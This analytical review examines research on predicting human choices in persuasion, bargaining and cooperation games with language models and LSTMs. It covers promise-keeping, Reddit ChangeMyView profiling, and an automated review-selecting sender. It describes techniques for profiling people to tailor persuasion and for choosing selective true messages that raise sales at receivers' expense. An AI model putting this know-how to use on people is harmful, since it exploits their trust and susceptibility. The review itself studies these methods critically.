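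The other filter removes a pair if both models have correlations below 0.3. Without it, base models beat aligned models in persuasion by 35 to 17 instead of 32 to 4, because the filter removes 13 of the 17 aligned wins and only three of the 35 base wins. The researchers write that base models win significantly at every setting of the two filters, but their table for persuasion includes a score of 39 to 28 with a *p*-value of 0.11. Base models are still ahead at every setting, but for persuasion, odds of about two to one are a fairer summary than eight to one.

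The filters also removed every pair with more than 34 billion parameters from the persuasion comparison. These larger models did poorly, with correlations of only 0.18 for the base version of Qwen2.5-72B and 0.20 for that of Llama-3-70B. Base models that put well over 90% of the probability on the two answers mostly reached a correlation of 0.3, while those that put closer to 80% on them mostly stayed around 0.2 or below. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how well they handled the answer format.

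The prompt format could also favour one model in each pair. Aligned models normally receive prompts with special markers that show who is speaking, whereas base models receive plain text. Base models won five times as often as aligned ones when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the markers, which base models had never learned to use. Base models also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons that used other wordings, such as asking the model to predict a participant's decision or to act selfishly. All of these comparisons came from bargaining and negotiation, because no persuasion pair passed the filters with a changed wording.

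### Where aligned models did better

In the first round, before any history existed, aligned models won more often than base models in all three GLEE games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Only the bargaining result is statistically significant (for persuasion, *p* = 0.21). From the second round on, base models led in persuasion by 31 to 8.

Aligned models also did better on two sets of decisions without any interaction history. They won 62 comparisons to 28 (2.2 to 1) on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, and 57 to 14 (4.1 to 1) on 2,416 matrix games that people played only once.

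The one-shot result is hard to interpret. In the paper's appendix, every model's correlation with human choices in these games is between about −0.13 and 0.16, so no pair would pass the 0.3 filter. Yet the researchers report that 71 pairs remained after filtering. Either they did not apply the filter here, or the table's numbers differ from the ones they used for the count. If the table is right, the models being compared could hardly predict these choices.

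The lottery correlations are much higher, often between 0.5 and 0.8, so comparing base and aligned models is more meaningful there. But the best base model and the best aligned model were almost equal, at 0.81 and 0.82. In all five Qwen pairs with at least 32 billion parameters, the base model had the higher correlation. Aligned models led by the most when their base models had done badly. For example, a 34-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama scored 0.25, while its aligned partner scored 0.75. Alignment may simply have helped these models understand the question.

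### Whether alignment teaches approved behaviour

The researchers attribute the whole pattern to a "normative bias". People who rate a model's answers during alignment reward cooperative and fair ones, so the aligned model predicts behaviour that people approve of, while real players bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. On this account, aligned models predict simple decisions well because people's behaviour there is close to the norm, and predict badly once players have built up a history of trust and betrayal.

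Their main direct evidence is that aligned models' forecasts for the one-shot games correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for base models. But equilibrium play is not the same as behaviour people approve of. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect. Raters who reward cooperation would push a model away from that equilibrium. A model's forecasts could be closer to equilibrium because it is better at working out payoffs, which has little to do with approval.

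The persuasion data would allow a more direct test of whether aligned models predict approved behaviour too often. If they do, they should, for instance, predict too much forgiveness after a seller has passed off a bad product as good. The researchers compare correlations, which don't show whether the predictions err in this direction.

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on norms, is that base models learn to continue patterns in text, and from the second round on the prompt contains the buyer's earlier decisions. A buyer who has said "yes" six times will probably say it again. In round one there is no pattern to continue, so this advantage disappears. The study compares language models only with one another, but researchers could check this explanation by also comparing them with a simple rule that predicts the buyer will repeat their last choice.

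*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the finding with a much larger dataset. It compared base and further-trained models on nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Further training made the models worse at predicting people in every domain tested. The average effects were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of training, but the gap grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

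A loss in every domain is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment helps where people follow norms, but differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Binz and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to each response, which penalises overconfidence, whereas correlation is largely unaffected by it. Their prompts also contained transcripts of whole sessions, so even simple tasks came with a history of the participant's answers. That fits the pattern explanation better than the normative one. Overconfidence doesn't fully explain the loss, however, because further training also reduced the share of responses that the models predicted correctly.

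Further training does not always make models worse at predicting people; the effect depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from such experiments, predicted people better than its starting model did, even on new tasks, with an average gain of 0.28 standard deviations. Fine-tuning also improved the Llama model's predictions in the hotel game.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results. This hardly changed forecast accuracy, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Personas can therefore make a group of synthetic players more varied, as in the hotel study, without helping to predict what a particular person will do. A customer's past choices are probably more useful than a demographic profile to a sender who wants to tailor messages.

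### When the receiver is an AI agent

As people let software buy and negotiate for them, some receivers will be language models. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested how well a predictor can learn an unfamiliar agent's habits from a few games. They used GLEE's bargaining and negotiation games but not its persuasion game.

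The training data came from 13 agents, each running on a different language model with the same instructions. The test agents were 91 programs that student teams had written for a competition. They ran on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 but differed in their instructions, control logic and fixed rules. The predictor had access only to between zero and 16 of an agent's earlier games, not to its code or prompt.

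Each decision becomes a row in a table. The row contains the state of the game, an embedding of the dialogue, a marker for the agent, and the internal activations of a small language model that has read the game so far. The researchers ignore this model's own answer. A second model, TabPFN, receives up to 3,000 decisions by the training agents along with the new agent's few games. TabPFN can make predictions from labelled rows without retraining.

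In bargaining, the best AUC for predicting whether the agent would accept an offer rose from 0.67 with no earlier games to 0.83 with 16. Without the activations, it was about 0.79. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with the same 16 games, reached about 0.77. TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.70 using only the small model's activations, compared with 0.59 using only that model's own answer. Removing the marker that identified the agent lowered the full model's AUC from 0.83 to 0.78, so the predictor had learned something about the particular agent as well as about agents in general.

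The original hotel experiment could not demonstrate this kind of individual knowledge for people. The comparison is uneven, since 16 complete games contain more evidence than a few hotel rounds. An agent also runs the same program in every game, and some of these agents followed fixed rules, which a predictor can discover. But knowledge about an agent can suddenly go out of date. Teams revised their agents between stages of the competition, so the researchers had to treat each version as a new agent.

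The evidence on how AI receivers respond to persuasion is more about what influences them than about how well they predict people. In GLEE, language models also played the persuasion game with each other, in some versions with free text and in others with a yes-or-no recommendation. When one buyer stayed for the whole game and the seller knew how much a good product was worth to that buyer, buyers made worse choices with free text than with yes-or-no recommendations. The share of good products they bought was about 14 percentage points lower, and the share of bad products they refused was about 13 points lower. Shapira and colleagues suggest that free-form language may add noise when buyers could have learned from the seller's record.

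These results are weak evidence about human buyers, because people in GLEE did either better than every language model or worse than every one, depending on the game and role.

### What remains of the 2022 ranking

Apel and colleagues had ranked the LSTM first and the Transformer second, and had found BERT's embeddings far worse than hand-crafted features. In the later tests with synthetic hotel players, the LSTM again beat the Transformer, along with Mamba and XGBoost, with every source of training data.

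The choice of network matters much less now, because the source of the training data makes a bigger difference. When trained only on synthetic players, the LSTM was about 72% to 80% accurate, depending on which language model had played the receiver. The fine-tuned Llama model, which is a Transformer, predicted people better than an LSTM trained on the same 110 players. This is consistent with the suggestion by Apel and colleagues that their Transformer lacked data, since Llama had been trained on a vast amount of text before it was fine-tuned on hotel games.

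Findings about learned text representations have changed more. Hand-crafted features worked for hotel reviews because every review had a positive and a negative part and covered familiar topics. Messages in GLEE have no such structure, so the researchers used TabSTAR, a model that takes text and the numbers in a table as input. It outperformed XGBoost in every comparison. In the study of AI agents, a small language model's activations improved forecasts even when the predictor already had an ordinary embedding of the dialogue. A sender who writes new messages for each campaign could therefore build a predictor without first paying people to define what makes a message persuasive.

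## Predicting people from what they say and write

Receivers in the hotel games could only accept or refuse, but people can also talk to a sales chatbot, and many have left years of posts online. A forecaster could use these words to learn things that past choices don't show, such as a plan the person has just made. But people also talk to get something from the listener. A customer who promises to sign tomorrow in return for a discount may plan to sign, or may only want the discount.

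### A cooperation game with promises

*Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how language models weigh promises against past behaviour. It uses records of 42 students at a Chinese university who each played a six-round game with each of five chatbots, for a total of 1,260 rounds. In each round, the student could chat with the bot before both chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, they earned 2 points each, and if both defected, they earned nothing. If only one defected, that player earned 3 points and the other nothing.

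A student who defected therefore gained a point if the bot cooperated and lost nothing if it defected. This gave students a reason to promise cooperation, so that the bot would cooperate, and then break the promise.

All five bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and each had instructions to show one personality trait very strongly: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. Two researchers read every conversation without seeing the choice that followed and noted whether the student had announced a choice. In 791 rounds students said they would cooperate, and in 30 they said they would defect. They kept 74% of their promises to cooperate.

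Eight language models with freely available weights, from 9 to 36 billion parameters, then predicted the students' choices. As in the comparison of base and aligned models, the researchers calculated each prediction from the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers. They asked every question twice, swapping the answer letters the second time, because some models favour one letter.

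The researchers varied how much information the models received. There were four options for the student's earlier choices: none, those from games with other bots, those from the current game, or all of them. There were five for the dialogue: none, other games, the current round, the current game so far, or everything. Of the 20 combinations, the researchers used the 19 that included some choices or dialogue. They tested on each student's second to fifth games so that every student had a record from another game.

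### What the dialogue added

The models had an AUC of 0.80 when given the full record of choices and no dialogue, 0.70 when given all the dialogue and no choices, and 0.79 when given both. When the prompt contained some record of choices, none of 18 comparisons between different amounts of dialogue showed a detectable difference. Past behaviour also helped forecasts in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, but the receivers in that study wrote nothing to compare it with.

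The dialogue added so little partly because 96% of students' announcements in the test rounds were promises to cooperate, so the announcement by itself had an AUC of only 0.55. Almost half of all defections came straight after such a promise.

The dialogue did change the predictions, however. The table covers the 646 test rounds in which a student announced a choice. It compares the accuracy of the models given only the current game's earlier choices, the models also given the current round's dialogue, and a simple rule that always predicts the announced choice.

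| Rounds | Number | Choices only | Choices and dialogue | Believe everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept their word | 470 | 76% | 95% | 100% |
| Student broke their word | 176 | 65% | 17% | 0% |
| All | 646 | 73% | 74% | 73% |

With the dialogue, the models made about 90 more correct predictions where students kept their word and about 85 fewer where they broke it. The two changes almost cancelled out, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the dialogue hardly mattered. The models ended up close to a rule that predicts everyone will keep their word. For a sales agent deciding whether to grant a concession, people who break their word are the expensive group, because they take the concession and don't deliver.

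This split alone does not prove that the models overestimated how often students would do what they announced. A forecaster who knew only that students kept 73% of their announcements should predict "kept" every time, and would be wrong about every broken one. That forecaster should still give each announcement only a 73% chance of being kept.

The models overestimated how often students would keep their word. When students announced a choice they had made earlier in the same game, the models gave them a 90% chance of following through, and they did so 73% of the time. When students announced something new, such as cooperation after defecting in every earlier round, the models gave them a 69% chance, but they followed through only 40% of the time. Across both groups, the forecasts implied that students would keep about 88 promises out of 100, and they kept about 70.

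Ignoring the dialogue would also have been a mistake. From past choices alone, the models gave students who announced something new only a 13% chance of following through. The announcement was evidence of a change of plan, which past choices couldn't show. With the dialogue, the models raised the probability by 56 percentage points to 69%, when a rise of about 27 points to 40% would have been right. The sample was only 53 rounds by 20 students, but the 69% is still outside the confidence interval for the true rate, 25% to 58%.

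### The inserted sentence

Students who make promises may differ from those who don't, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of a promise directly. They took 308 rounds in which the student had not announced a choice and added an invented line to the dialogue saying that the student would cooperate or defect. Accuracy rose from 75% to 98% when the line matched what the student really did, and fell to 8% when it contradicted it.

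A sensible forecaster would also change many predictions after such a line, so the researchers needed a standard for how much change is reasonable. They compared the effect of adding an invented promise to cooperate with the effect of swapping the student's previous choice in the record. They measured each effect as the change in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted probability of cooperation. On average, adding the promise moved the log-odds 1.34 times as much as swapping the previous choice, with a range from 0.63 to 2.60 across the eight models.

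The corresponding ratio in the students' real behaviour was 0.35. A promise to cooperate roughly doubled the odds of cooperation compared with no announcement, and having cooperated in the previous round multiplied the odds by nearly seven.

These two ratios are not fully comparable. The analysis of real behaviour included only the latest round, so a student's previous choice also reflected how cooperative that student generally was. When the researchers swapped the previous choice in a prompt, they left the choices from earlier rounds unchanged, which probably weakened the swap's effect. So the true gap may be smaller than it appears. The overconfident probabilities are stronger evidence because they come from promises students really made.

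### A record of kept and broken promises

What people say is a less reliable guide to what they will do when they have just broken a promise, but the models made little allowance for this. Students who had already broken their word in the current game cooperated 29% of the time. The models predicted 60% when given the earlier choices and the current dialogue, and 49% when also given the conversations from earlier rounds, which contained the broken promises.

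Zhang and colleagues then replaced the earlier conversations with a short list of what the student had said and done in each round. For students who announced something new, this lowered the predicted chance of keeping their word from 69% to 40%, the same as the actual rate.

The prompts with earlier conversations already included the choices that followed those conversations. The list therefore added little information, but it meant the models did not have to match each promise to its outcome. A company could keep such a list for every customer, but it would need software to recognise promises, which people did in this experiment.

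### The bot's personality

A second average also hid opposite errors. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable bot and 54.5% with the extraverted one. Given all the choices and dialogue, the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. These predictions were about 6 points too low for the agreeable bot and 9 points too high for the extraverted one, but the average error across all five bots was only 0.1 points.

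AUC did not reveal the problem either, because it measures only ranking. A company using these forecasts to choose its sales agent's personality would have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

Students may have responded to what the bots did as well as to how they talked. The agreeable bot cooperated in 89% of rounds, the extraverted one in 72%, and the neurotic one, which cooperated least, in 68%. But students cooperated somewhat more with the neurotic bot than with the extraverted one, although that difference was not significant. Students also cooperated slightly more with bots whose main trait they shared. The models' predictions mostly did not reflect this, even when the researchers gave the models the students' personality scores.

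These results come from students at one university who played a short game for little money. The models were fairly small, had no training on the task, and ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Larger models that reason before they answer might weigh promises better, but there is some evidence that a stronger model, GPT-5, has a similar weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of *Large Language Models Can Predict Human Strategic Decisions*, by Gonzalez-Fernandez, Lu and Normann, GPT-5 predicted choices in three one-shot games from what players had said beforehand. It was more accurate on average than human forecasters, but much less accurate for defection than for cooperation. Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which human observers made the same kind of error, overestimating how often people keep promises.

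### When promises are reliable

How much a forecaster should trust a promise depends on what the speaker gains by breaking it. In the student game, everyone knew that the sixth round was the last, and cooperation fell from 82% in the first round to 42% in the sixth. A student could break a promise in the last round without losing the bot's cooperation later.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a similar game without a known ending. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Most of the 234 participants played against GPT-5.2, and some against another person. People who played the AI cooperated in about 92% of first rounds if they had chatted with it before the game, and in 58% if there was no chat. A forecaster who believed promises in this setting would seldom be wrong, but always predicting cooperation would work about as well, so even truthful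 promises can add little to a forecast.

The paper also reports that players followed their stated rules for cooperation in 94% to 98% of cases but carried out threats to punish a defector in only half. These figures combine people with the AI, GPT-5.2, which made most of the statements. The paper's counts imply that people made only about 23 of the 441 statements about conditional cooperation before the games, and at most about 14 of the 108 threats. The figures therefore mostly measure how often GPT-5.2's actions matched its statements, and are a weak guide to which human statements to believe.

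The two experiments also differ in their payoffs, players and bots, so they can't show that the known ending caused the broken promises. But they do suggest that a sales agent should not trust a regular customer and someone it will never deal with again equally.

### ChangeMyView

People also write a great deal that isn't addressed to the forecaster, where they have less reason to mislead it. Much of the research on such writing uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they reply with the Greek letter delta and explain why. A delta is a public statement that a view has changed, so it doesn't show whether the person will act differently.

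In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions. They paired each argument that earned a delta with a failed argument from the same discussion that used similar words, and trained simple models to pick the winner. A model that compared the wording of each argument with the original post was right 65.1% of the time on new pairs. A model that used only the words of the arguments was right 59.6% of the time, and one that used only their length did about as well. Successful arguments tended to be longer, and a smaller share of their content words came from the original post, perhaps because they brought in new points.

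Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their mind. Their best AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. In a small pilot, people who compared two posts and guessed which author was open to persuasion did no better than chance. How someone states an opinion therefore seems to reveal little about whether they will give it up, which is a reason to look at what else they have written.

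### Profiles from earlier posts

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used 1,676 ChangeMyView posts by 1,326 authors who had each written at least 15 earlier posts or comments on Reddit. Their system predicts whether a particular comment changed the author's view, in four steps:

1. A query generator reads the new post and writes a search query about something the post doesn't reveal about its author. For a post on healthcare, it might ask whether the author values personal freedom more than collective benefit.
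2. A search program finds the author's earlier posts and comments that best match the query.
3. A profiler turns them into a short list of traits that seem relevant to the new post.
4. A predictor receives the profile, the post and the comment, with instructions to take on the author's identity, and answers whether the comment would change their mind.

Nobody had labelled which old posts reveal how to persuade someone, so Park and colleagues used the success of a fixed predictor as the training signal. The profiler wrote 16 profiles from each sample of an author's old posts. The researchers scored each profile by how well the predictor did with it, and trained the profiler to write more like the high-scoring ones. They then scored each old post by the success of the profiles that drew on it, and trained the query generator to find high-scoring posts.

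This signal is rough. The typical post in the training data had only one comment that earned a delta, so a profile's score depended heavily on whether the predictor got that comment right.

The table shows results for three predictors. Each cell gives the F1 score for comments that changed the author's view, followed by the AUC.

| Information about the author | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
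|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 / 0.57 | 32.8 / 0.65 | 25.3 / 0.64 |
| Old posts found by search, without a profile | 29.5 / 0.54 | 41.8 / 0.66 | 13.2 / 0.63 |
| Summary of the author's whole history | 32.4 / 0.60 | 40.6 / 0.66 | 11.3 / 0.62 |
| Learned profile | 40.0 / 0.62 | 46.6 / 0.68 | 27.9 / 0.63 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that F1 rose from 33 to 47 for the larger Llama model, but AUC rose only from 0.65 to 0.68. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on how readily a model answers "yes". For GPT-4o mini, the profile raised F1 but slightly lowered AUC, so it probably made the model answer "yes" more readily without making it better at telling the comments apart.

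Predictions often got worse with more of an author's history. The larger Llama model had an F1 of 37.0 when it received an author's latest ten posts and comments directly, but 26.1 with the latest 500, which was lower than its score with no history. Profiles limited to demographic facts also did worse than the learned profiles with all three predictors. Binz and colleagues similarly found that facts such as age and education hardly improve predictions of a person's choices.

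Most of the benefit seems to come from the profiler. With randomly chosen old posts instead of the learned search, the larger Llama model still reached an F1 of 43.0. The profiler also sees the new post, so a profile may partly restate the opinion in that post instead of adding information from the author's past.

GPT-5, a stronger predictor, gained little from the profiles. Its F1 was 37.2 without any information about the author and 37.9 with a profile. The researchers had trained the query generator and profiler for GPT-4o mini, and they expect a larger gain from training them for GPT-5. Even without a profile, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o mini with one, so using a better model improved predictions more than adding personal information did.

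### Whether the profiles describe the person

Park and colleagues found no type of trait that improved predictions for every kind of post. With the smaller Llama model, for example, more mentions of personality traits went with better predictions when the author was interpreting something outside politics and morality, and with worse predictions when the author was judging something. The details are uncertain, because the paper's text describes a benefit from reasoning styles for political judgements and a disadvantage for moral ones, but a table in its appendix has the opposite signs.

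Which old posts were useful also depended on the predictor. On average, only about one of the five most useful posts for one model was also among the five most useful for another, and the models' rankings of all the old posts were almost unrelated. Park and colleagues conclude that each predictor needs its own profiles.

This conclusion is reasonable for someone building a forecasting system, but it weakens the idea that the profiles reveal what persuades a person. If an old post showed that its author responds to practical arguments, it should help any competent predictor. The near-total disagreement between models suggests that the scores largely reflect how each model reacts to a prompt. A profile that improves a forecast therefore may not describe how to change the author's mind. Whether tailored messages persuade better is a separate question.

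The test was also narrow. Every post in the data had at least one comment that earned a delta, so the system had to identify which comment persuaded someone who was open to persuasion. In the earlier data, about 70% of authors whose posts attracted many replies did not change their view. The test set contained only 168 posts by 69 authors. The paper states that no author appears in more than one part of the data, but its totals add up only if the same 69 authors are in both the test set and the set used to check the system during development.

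The researchers describe the system as a tool for prediction and note that it does not write persuasive messages. But they instruct the profiler to produce a profile "optimized for persuasive messaging", and a sender could give that profile directly to a model that writes such messages.

### Choices after a conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested whether a conversation unrelated to a choice helps a model predict that choice. A chatbot talked with 1,648 people about a subject such as music and then gave them one of six choice problems. Some problems tested whether describing the same options differently changes people's choices, and others tested whether people favour an option because it is the current one. GPT-4.1 predicted each choice from the person's demographic details, with or without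 the conversation. Including the conversation raised accuracy from 47% to 63% on a choice between public transport and a car, and from 62% to 76% on an investment decision, but did not help on the other four problems. When the researchers replaced people's replies with random text, accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement seems to have come from the chatbot's side of the conversation or from its structure rather than from what people said.

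Pilli and Nallur warn that a system could use a conversation to work out when someone is easy to influence. Their results suggest that the system might not need to learn anything about the individual. After conversations that required people to compare and memorise figures, the wording of the options had a clearly stronger effect on their choices in two of the problems. A sender that controls the conversation could use such tasks on everyone.

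## An automated sender that chooses messages with a predictor

A sender who can predict a customer's response to each available review can show the one most likely to sell the current hotel, but this is short-sighted over several rounds because that review may make the customer distrust the next one. In *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games*, Raifer, Rotman and colleagues (2022) built a program that tries to account for both the current sale and the customer's later trust. It plays the travel agent in the original ten-round hotel game and learned from the 408 training games that Apel and colleagues had collected.

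### How the program picks a review

The program has two predictors. The decision model estimates the probability that the receiver will accept the current hotel after reading a particular review. The value model estimates how many hotels the sender will go on to sell if it shows that review. Both are LSTMs that take as input the 42 hand-crafted text features and 20 features of the game, such as the share of earlier offers the receiver accepted.

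Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go, combines the decision model and the value model. The search starts from the current round, which has seven branches, one for each review. It picks a branch, uses the decision model to simulate the receiver's answer, and moves on to the next round. When it reaches a position it has not explored, it uses the value model's estimate as a first guess of that position's value. It then updates the average result of every review along the path and starts again. It returns most often to reviews that have done well, but also tries less-tested ones in case their early results were unlucky.

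The search has to weigh the chance of acceptance now against the chance of acceptance later. One of the test hotels has scores of 4.2, 4.2, 6.3, 6.7, 7.1, 8.3 and 10, with a mean of 6.69, so a receiver who goes loses 1.31 points on average. The sender can show the glowing review behind the 10 or the moderate one behind the 6.7. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the receiver accepts 80% of the time after the glowing review and 35% after the moderate one. Five of the seven possible draws are bad, meaning below 8. Suppose also that a bad draw after the glowing review makes the receiver lose trust and accept each later offer with a probability of 60%, compared with 80% after a good draw. The average is then about 66%. After the moderate review, a bad draw is no surprise, and the probability is 75% either way.

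| Review shown | Sale now | Total with 7 rounds left | Total with 2 rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing | 0.80 | 5.40 | 2.11 |
| Moderate | 0.35 | 5.60 | 1.85 |

The glowing review adds 0.45 of a sale now but reduces sales by about 0.09 in every later round, so it raises total sales only when fewer than five rounds remain.

The real program can make this calculation only if its models have learned how people react to being misled, and they may have learned little about this from the training games. After a low draw, receivers in those games were slightly more likely to go, which is the opposite of the punishment in the example. The value model also learned from games in which people chose the reviews, so it estimates what a human sender would have sold from that point on.

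### The predictor

Raifer and colleagues tested how well several models predicted a real receiver's next choice in the 101 test games.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, hand-crafted features | 82.4% | 73.2 |
| LSTM, BERT | 80.8% | 68.3 |
| Support vector machine, hand-crafted features | 79.5% | 68.5 |
| Support vector machine, BERT | 75.8% | 52.0 |
| Predict "go" if the receiver accepted at least half of the earlier offers | 69.9% | 45.2 |
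| Random guess, "go" 72% of the time | 60.0% | 50.0 |

With hand-crafted features, the LSTM beat the support vector machine by 2.9 percentage points, or about 29 of 1,010 choices. The paper reports no significance test. The support vector machine also had the 20 game features, which summarise the history as averages, so it lacked little except the order of events. Replacing the hand-crafted text features with BERT lowered the support vector machine's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than the LSTM's lead.

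The 82.4% is not directly comparable with the 76.9% that the joint LSTM of Apel and colleagues achieved with text and behaviour. The LSTM had to forecast the whole suffix, whereas the newer model predicts only the next choice and knows all the earlier ones. The newer model also receives inputs that Apel and colleagues left out because receivers never see them, such as whether the hotel's mean score and the score behind the review are high, medium or low.

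A sender knows the hidden scores, so using them is reasonable, but they could mislead the search. Receivers can react only to the text. In the records, better hotels have better reviews, so a model may attribute part of a review's effect to the quality of the hotel. It would then underestimate how many people accept a bad hotel after reading a glowing review.

The value model, which estimates the long-term effect of a review, was much weaker than the decision model. It was hardly better than a rule that ignores both the review and the receiver and always predicts the average for that round. The model predicted the exact number of future sales 38.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the rule, but its typical error was slightly larger, at 1.11 sales against 1.08.

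### Results against simulated receivers

Most of the testing used six simulated receivers. Two were the LSTM decision models, one with hand-crafted features and one with BERT. The other four were copies of the hand-crafted-feature model with the probability of acceptance raised or lowered by 10 or 20 percentage points. Every sender played 1,000 games against each receiver. The table gives the average number of hotels sold out of ten.

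| Sender | Receiver with hand-crafted features | Receiver with BERT | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 7.12 | 7.04 | 7.02 |
| Always the highest-scoring review | 6.77 | 7.82 | 6.89 |
| A random review | 6.54 | 6.67 | 6.53 |
| Always the median review | 6.46 | 6.85 | 6.45 |
| Highest for good hotels, lowest for bad ones | 6.21 | 6.86 | 6.25 |

The program sold the most hotels on average among these senders, but only 0.13 more than always showing the highest-scoring review. Showing the median review, which represents a hotel fairly, sold slightly fewer hotels than showing a random one, so any trust this built did not make up for the lost sales.

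The choice of receivers favoured the program. The program used the LSTM with hand-crafted features as its decision model, so in the first column it was in effect playing against its own predictor. Four of the other five receivers were variations on that predictor. Against the BERT receiver, the only one with a different design, always showing the highest-scoring review sold 0.78 more hotels than the program did. If only the two unmodified receivers counted, this simple rule would win by about 7.3 to 7.1.

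But the shared design does not explain everything. When Raifer and colleagues used the BERT model as the program's predictor, the program sold 7.23 hotels to the BERT receiver, still well below the 7.82 sold by showing the highest-scoring review in every round. The program could have done the same, and it had the right model of the receiver, so the search or the weak value model must have led it to choose a worse strategy.

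Searching for the message with the best prediction can also lead the sender to pick one the model overrates, a problem that a good accuracy score can hide. Suppose two reviews each persuade 60% of readers, but the model predicts 55% for the first and 68% for the second. The sender will pick the second and expect too many sales. Each round offers seven reviews, so the search has many chances to find the model's largest overestimates.

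The researchers also report that the program adapts to the receiver, since it showed higher-scoring reviews to receivers who accepted more readily. The adaptation was very small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score of the chosen reviews rose from 0.483 for the most reluctant receiver to 0.491 for the most willing one, even though the first accepted about five offers and the second almost nine.

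In another version of the game, senders could pass on only a review's score. People's choices were harder to predict in that version (77.0% accuracy), but a program built for it sold 7.53 hotels to its matching receiver, compared with 7.12 in the text version. Better predictions did not go with more sales, though the comparison is loose because the two versions involved different people.

### The test on people

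Raifer and colleagues then had the program play against 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using the test hotels and the attention checks from the original experiment. Another 100 people played against a sender that followed the strongest simple rule in the simulations, which was to always show the highest-scoring review.

| Sender | Hotels sold | Receiver's points | Receivers who accepted nine or ten hotels |
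|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 7.44 | 1.03 | 30 of 100 |
| Always the highest-scoring review | 8.03 | 2.21 | 50 of 100 |

The simple rule sold 0.59 more hotels per game. The paper reports no significance test, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is about 2.7 times its standard error if people varied as much as in the original training games, where the standard deviation was 1.52 acceptances. The program sold about as many hotels as the human senders in the earlier experiment, who averaged 7.36, although those senders played with different people at a different time.

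Among receivers who accepted at most eight hotels, the two senders were almost equal, at 6.51 and 6.60 sales. The researchers describe these receivers as people who considered the hotels more carefully. But this comparison selects receivers by the outcome it is meant to explain. If glowing reviews persuade someone to accept nine hotels instead of seven, that person is left out of the comparison, and the simple rule's two extra sales aren't counted.

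The simulations had ranked the two senders in the wrong order. They had also underestimated how readily people accept glowing reviews, since the simple rule sold 6.89 hotels in the simulations and 8.03 to people. The BERT receiver came much closer, with 7.82 for the simple rule and 7.04 for the program, even though it was the less accurate of the two models at predicting single choices. This is only one comparison, so the result could be luck, but a company that picked its simulated customers by their accuracy would have chosen the model that ranked the senders wrongly.

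### What receivers earned

In the simulations, senders that sold more hotels generally left receivers with fewer points. Across senders, the correlation between average hotels sold and average receiver points was −0.76. Simulated receivers earned the most points with the sender that showed the median review and the sender that showed the lowest review of bad hotels. Their scores with the program were among the lowest.

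The game is not zero-sum, so a sale doesn't always hurt the receiver. On the test hotels, a receiver who goes only to the six good ones earns 5.61 points on average. Two of the bad hotels almost break even, so a receiver who adds them still earns 5.27. Adding the second-worst hotel lowers the total to 3.96, and then adding the worst lowers it to 0.51. A sender could therefore sell eight hotels while lowering the receiver's average total by only 0.34 points, and the two players have a serious conflict of interest over only two of the ten hotels.

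The negative correlation probably arises because most senders sell the good hotels, so a sender that sells more does so largely by selling bad ones. The correlation also depends on which senders the researchers included, and it comes from simulated receivers that copy people's choices without trying to earn points.

With people, the simple rule sold more hotels than the program and also left receivers with more points, 2.21 compared with 1.03. The program sold more of the four hotels that lose points on average and fewer of the six that gain them. But the gap in points exaggerates the difference between the senders. The paper's figures imply that the 50 people who accepted nine or ten hotels from the simple rule earned 3.7 points each. Even if everyone who refused a single hotel had refused the worst one, the expected figure would be only about 2.4. Lucky draws probably explain the rest and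 account for more than half of the gap between the two senders.

Neither sender helped receivers much. Receivers who accepted at most eight hotels accepted about six and a half on average and earned about 0.7 points with either sender. Picking the same number of hotels at random would have earned them about 0.3 points, and choosing perfectly would have earned them more than 5.5.

Whether this is manipulation depends partly on whether the comparison is with no reviews or with informative ones. The program showed only real guests' reviews, but it chose them solely for their effect on sales, and its objective did not count the receiver's losses. People who played against it still averaged more than the zero points they would have earned by staying home every time, so the experiment does not show that the reviews left them worse off than having no reviews. But it does show that a sender restricted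 to true statements can withhold nearly all the benefit of informative reviews.

Prediction contributed little to that result. A rule with no model of the receiver sold more hotels, and for the four hotels where the researchers compared choices, human senders showed higher-scoring reviews than the program did. For hotels with a mean score below 7.5, 92.5% of the reviews the program showed praised the location. This may reflect a lack of alternatives rather than a deliberate tactic, because only two of the test hotels score that low, and few of their 14 combined reviews may have lacked such praise.

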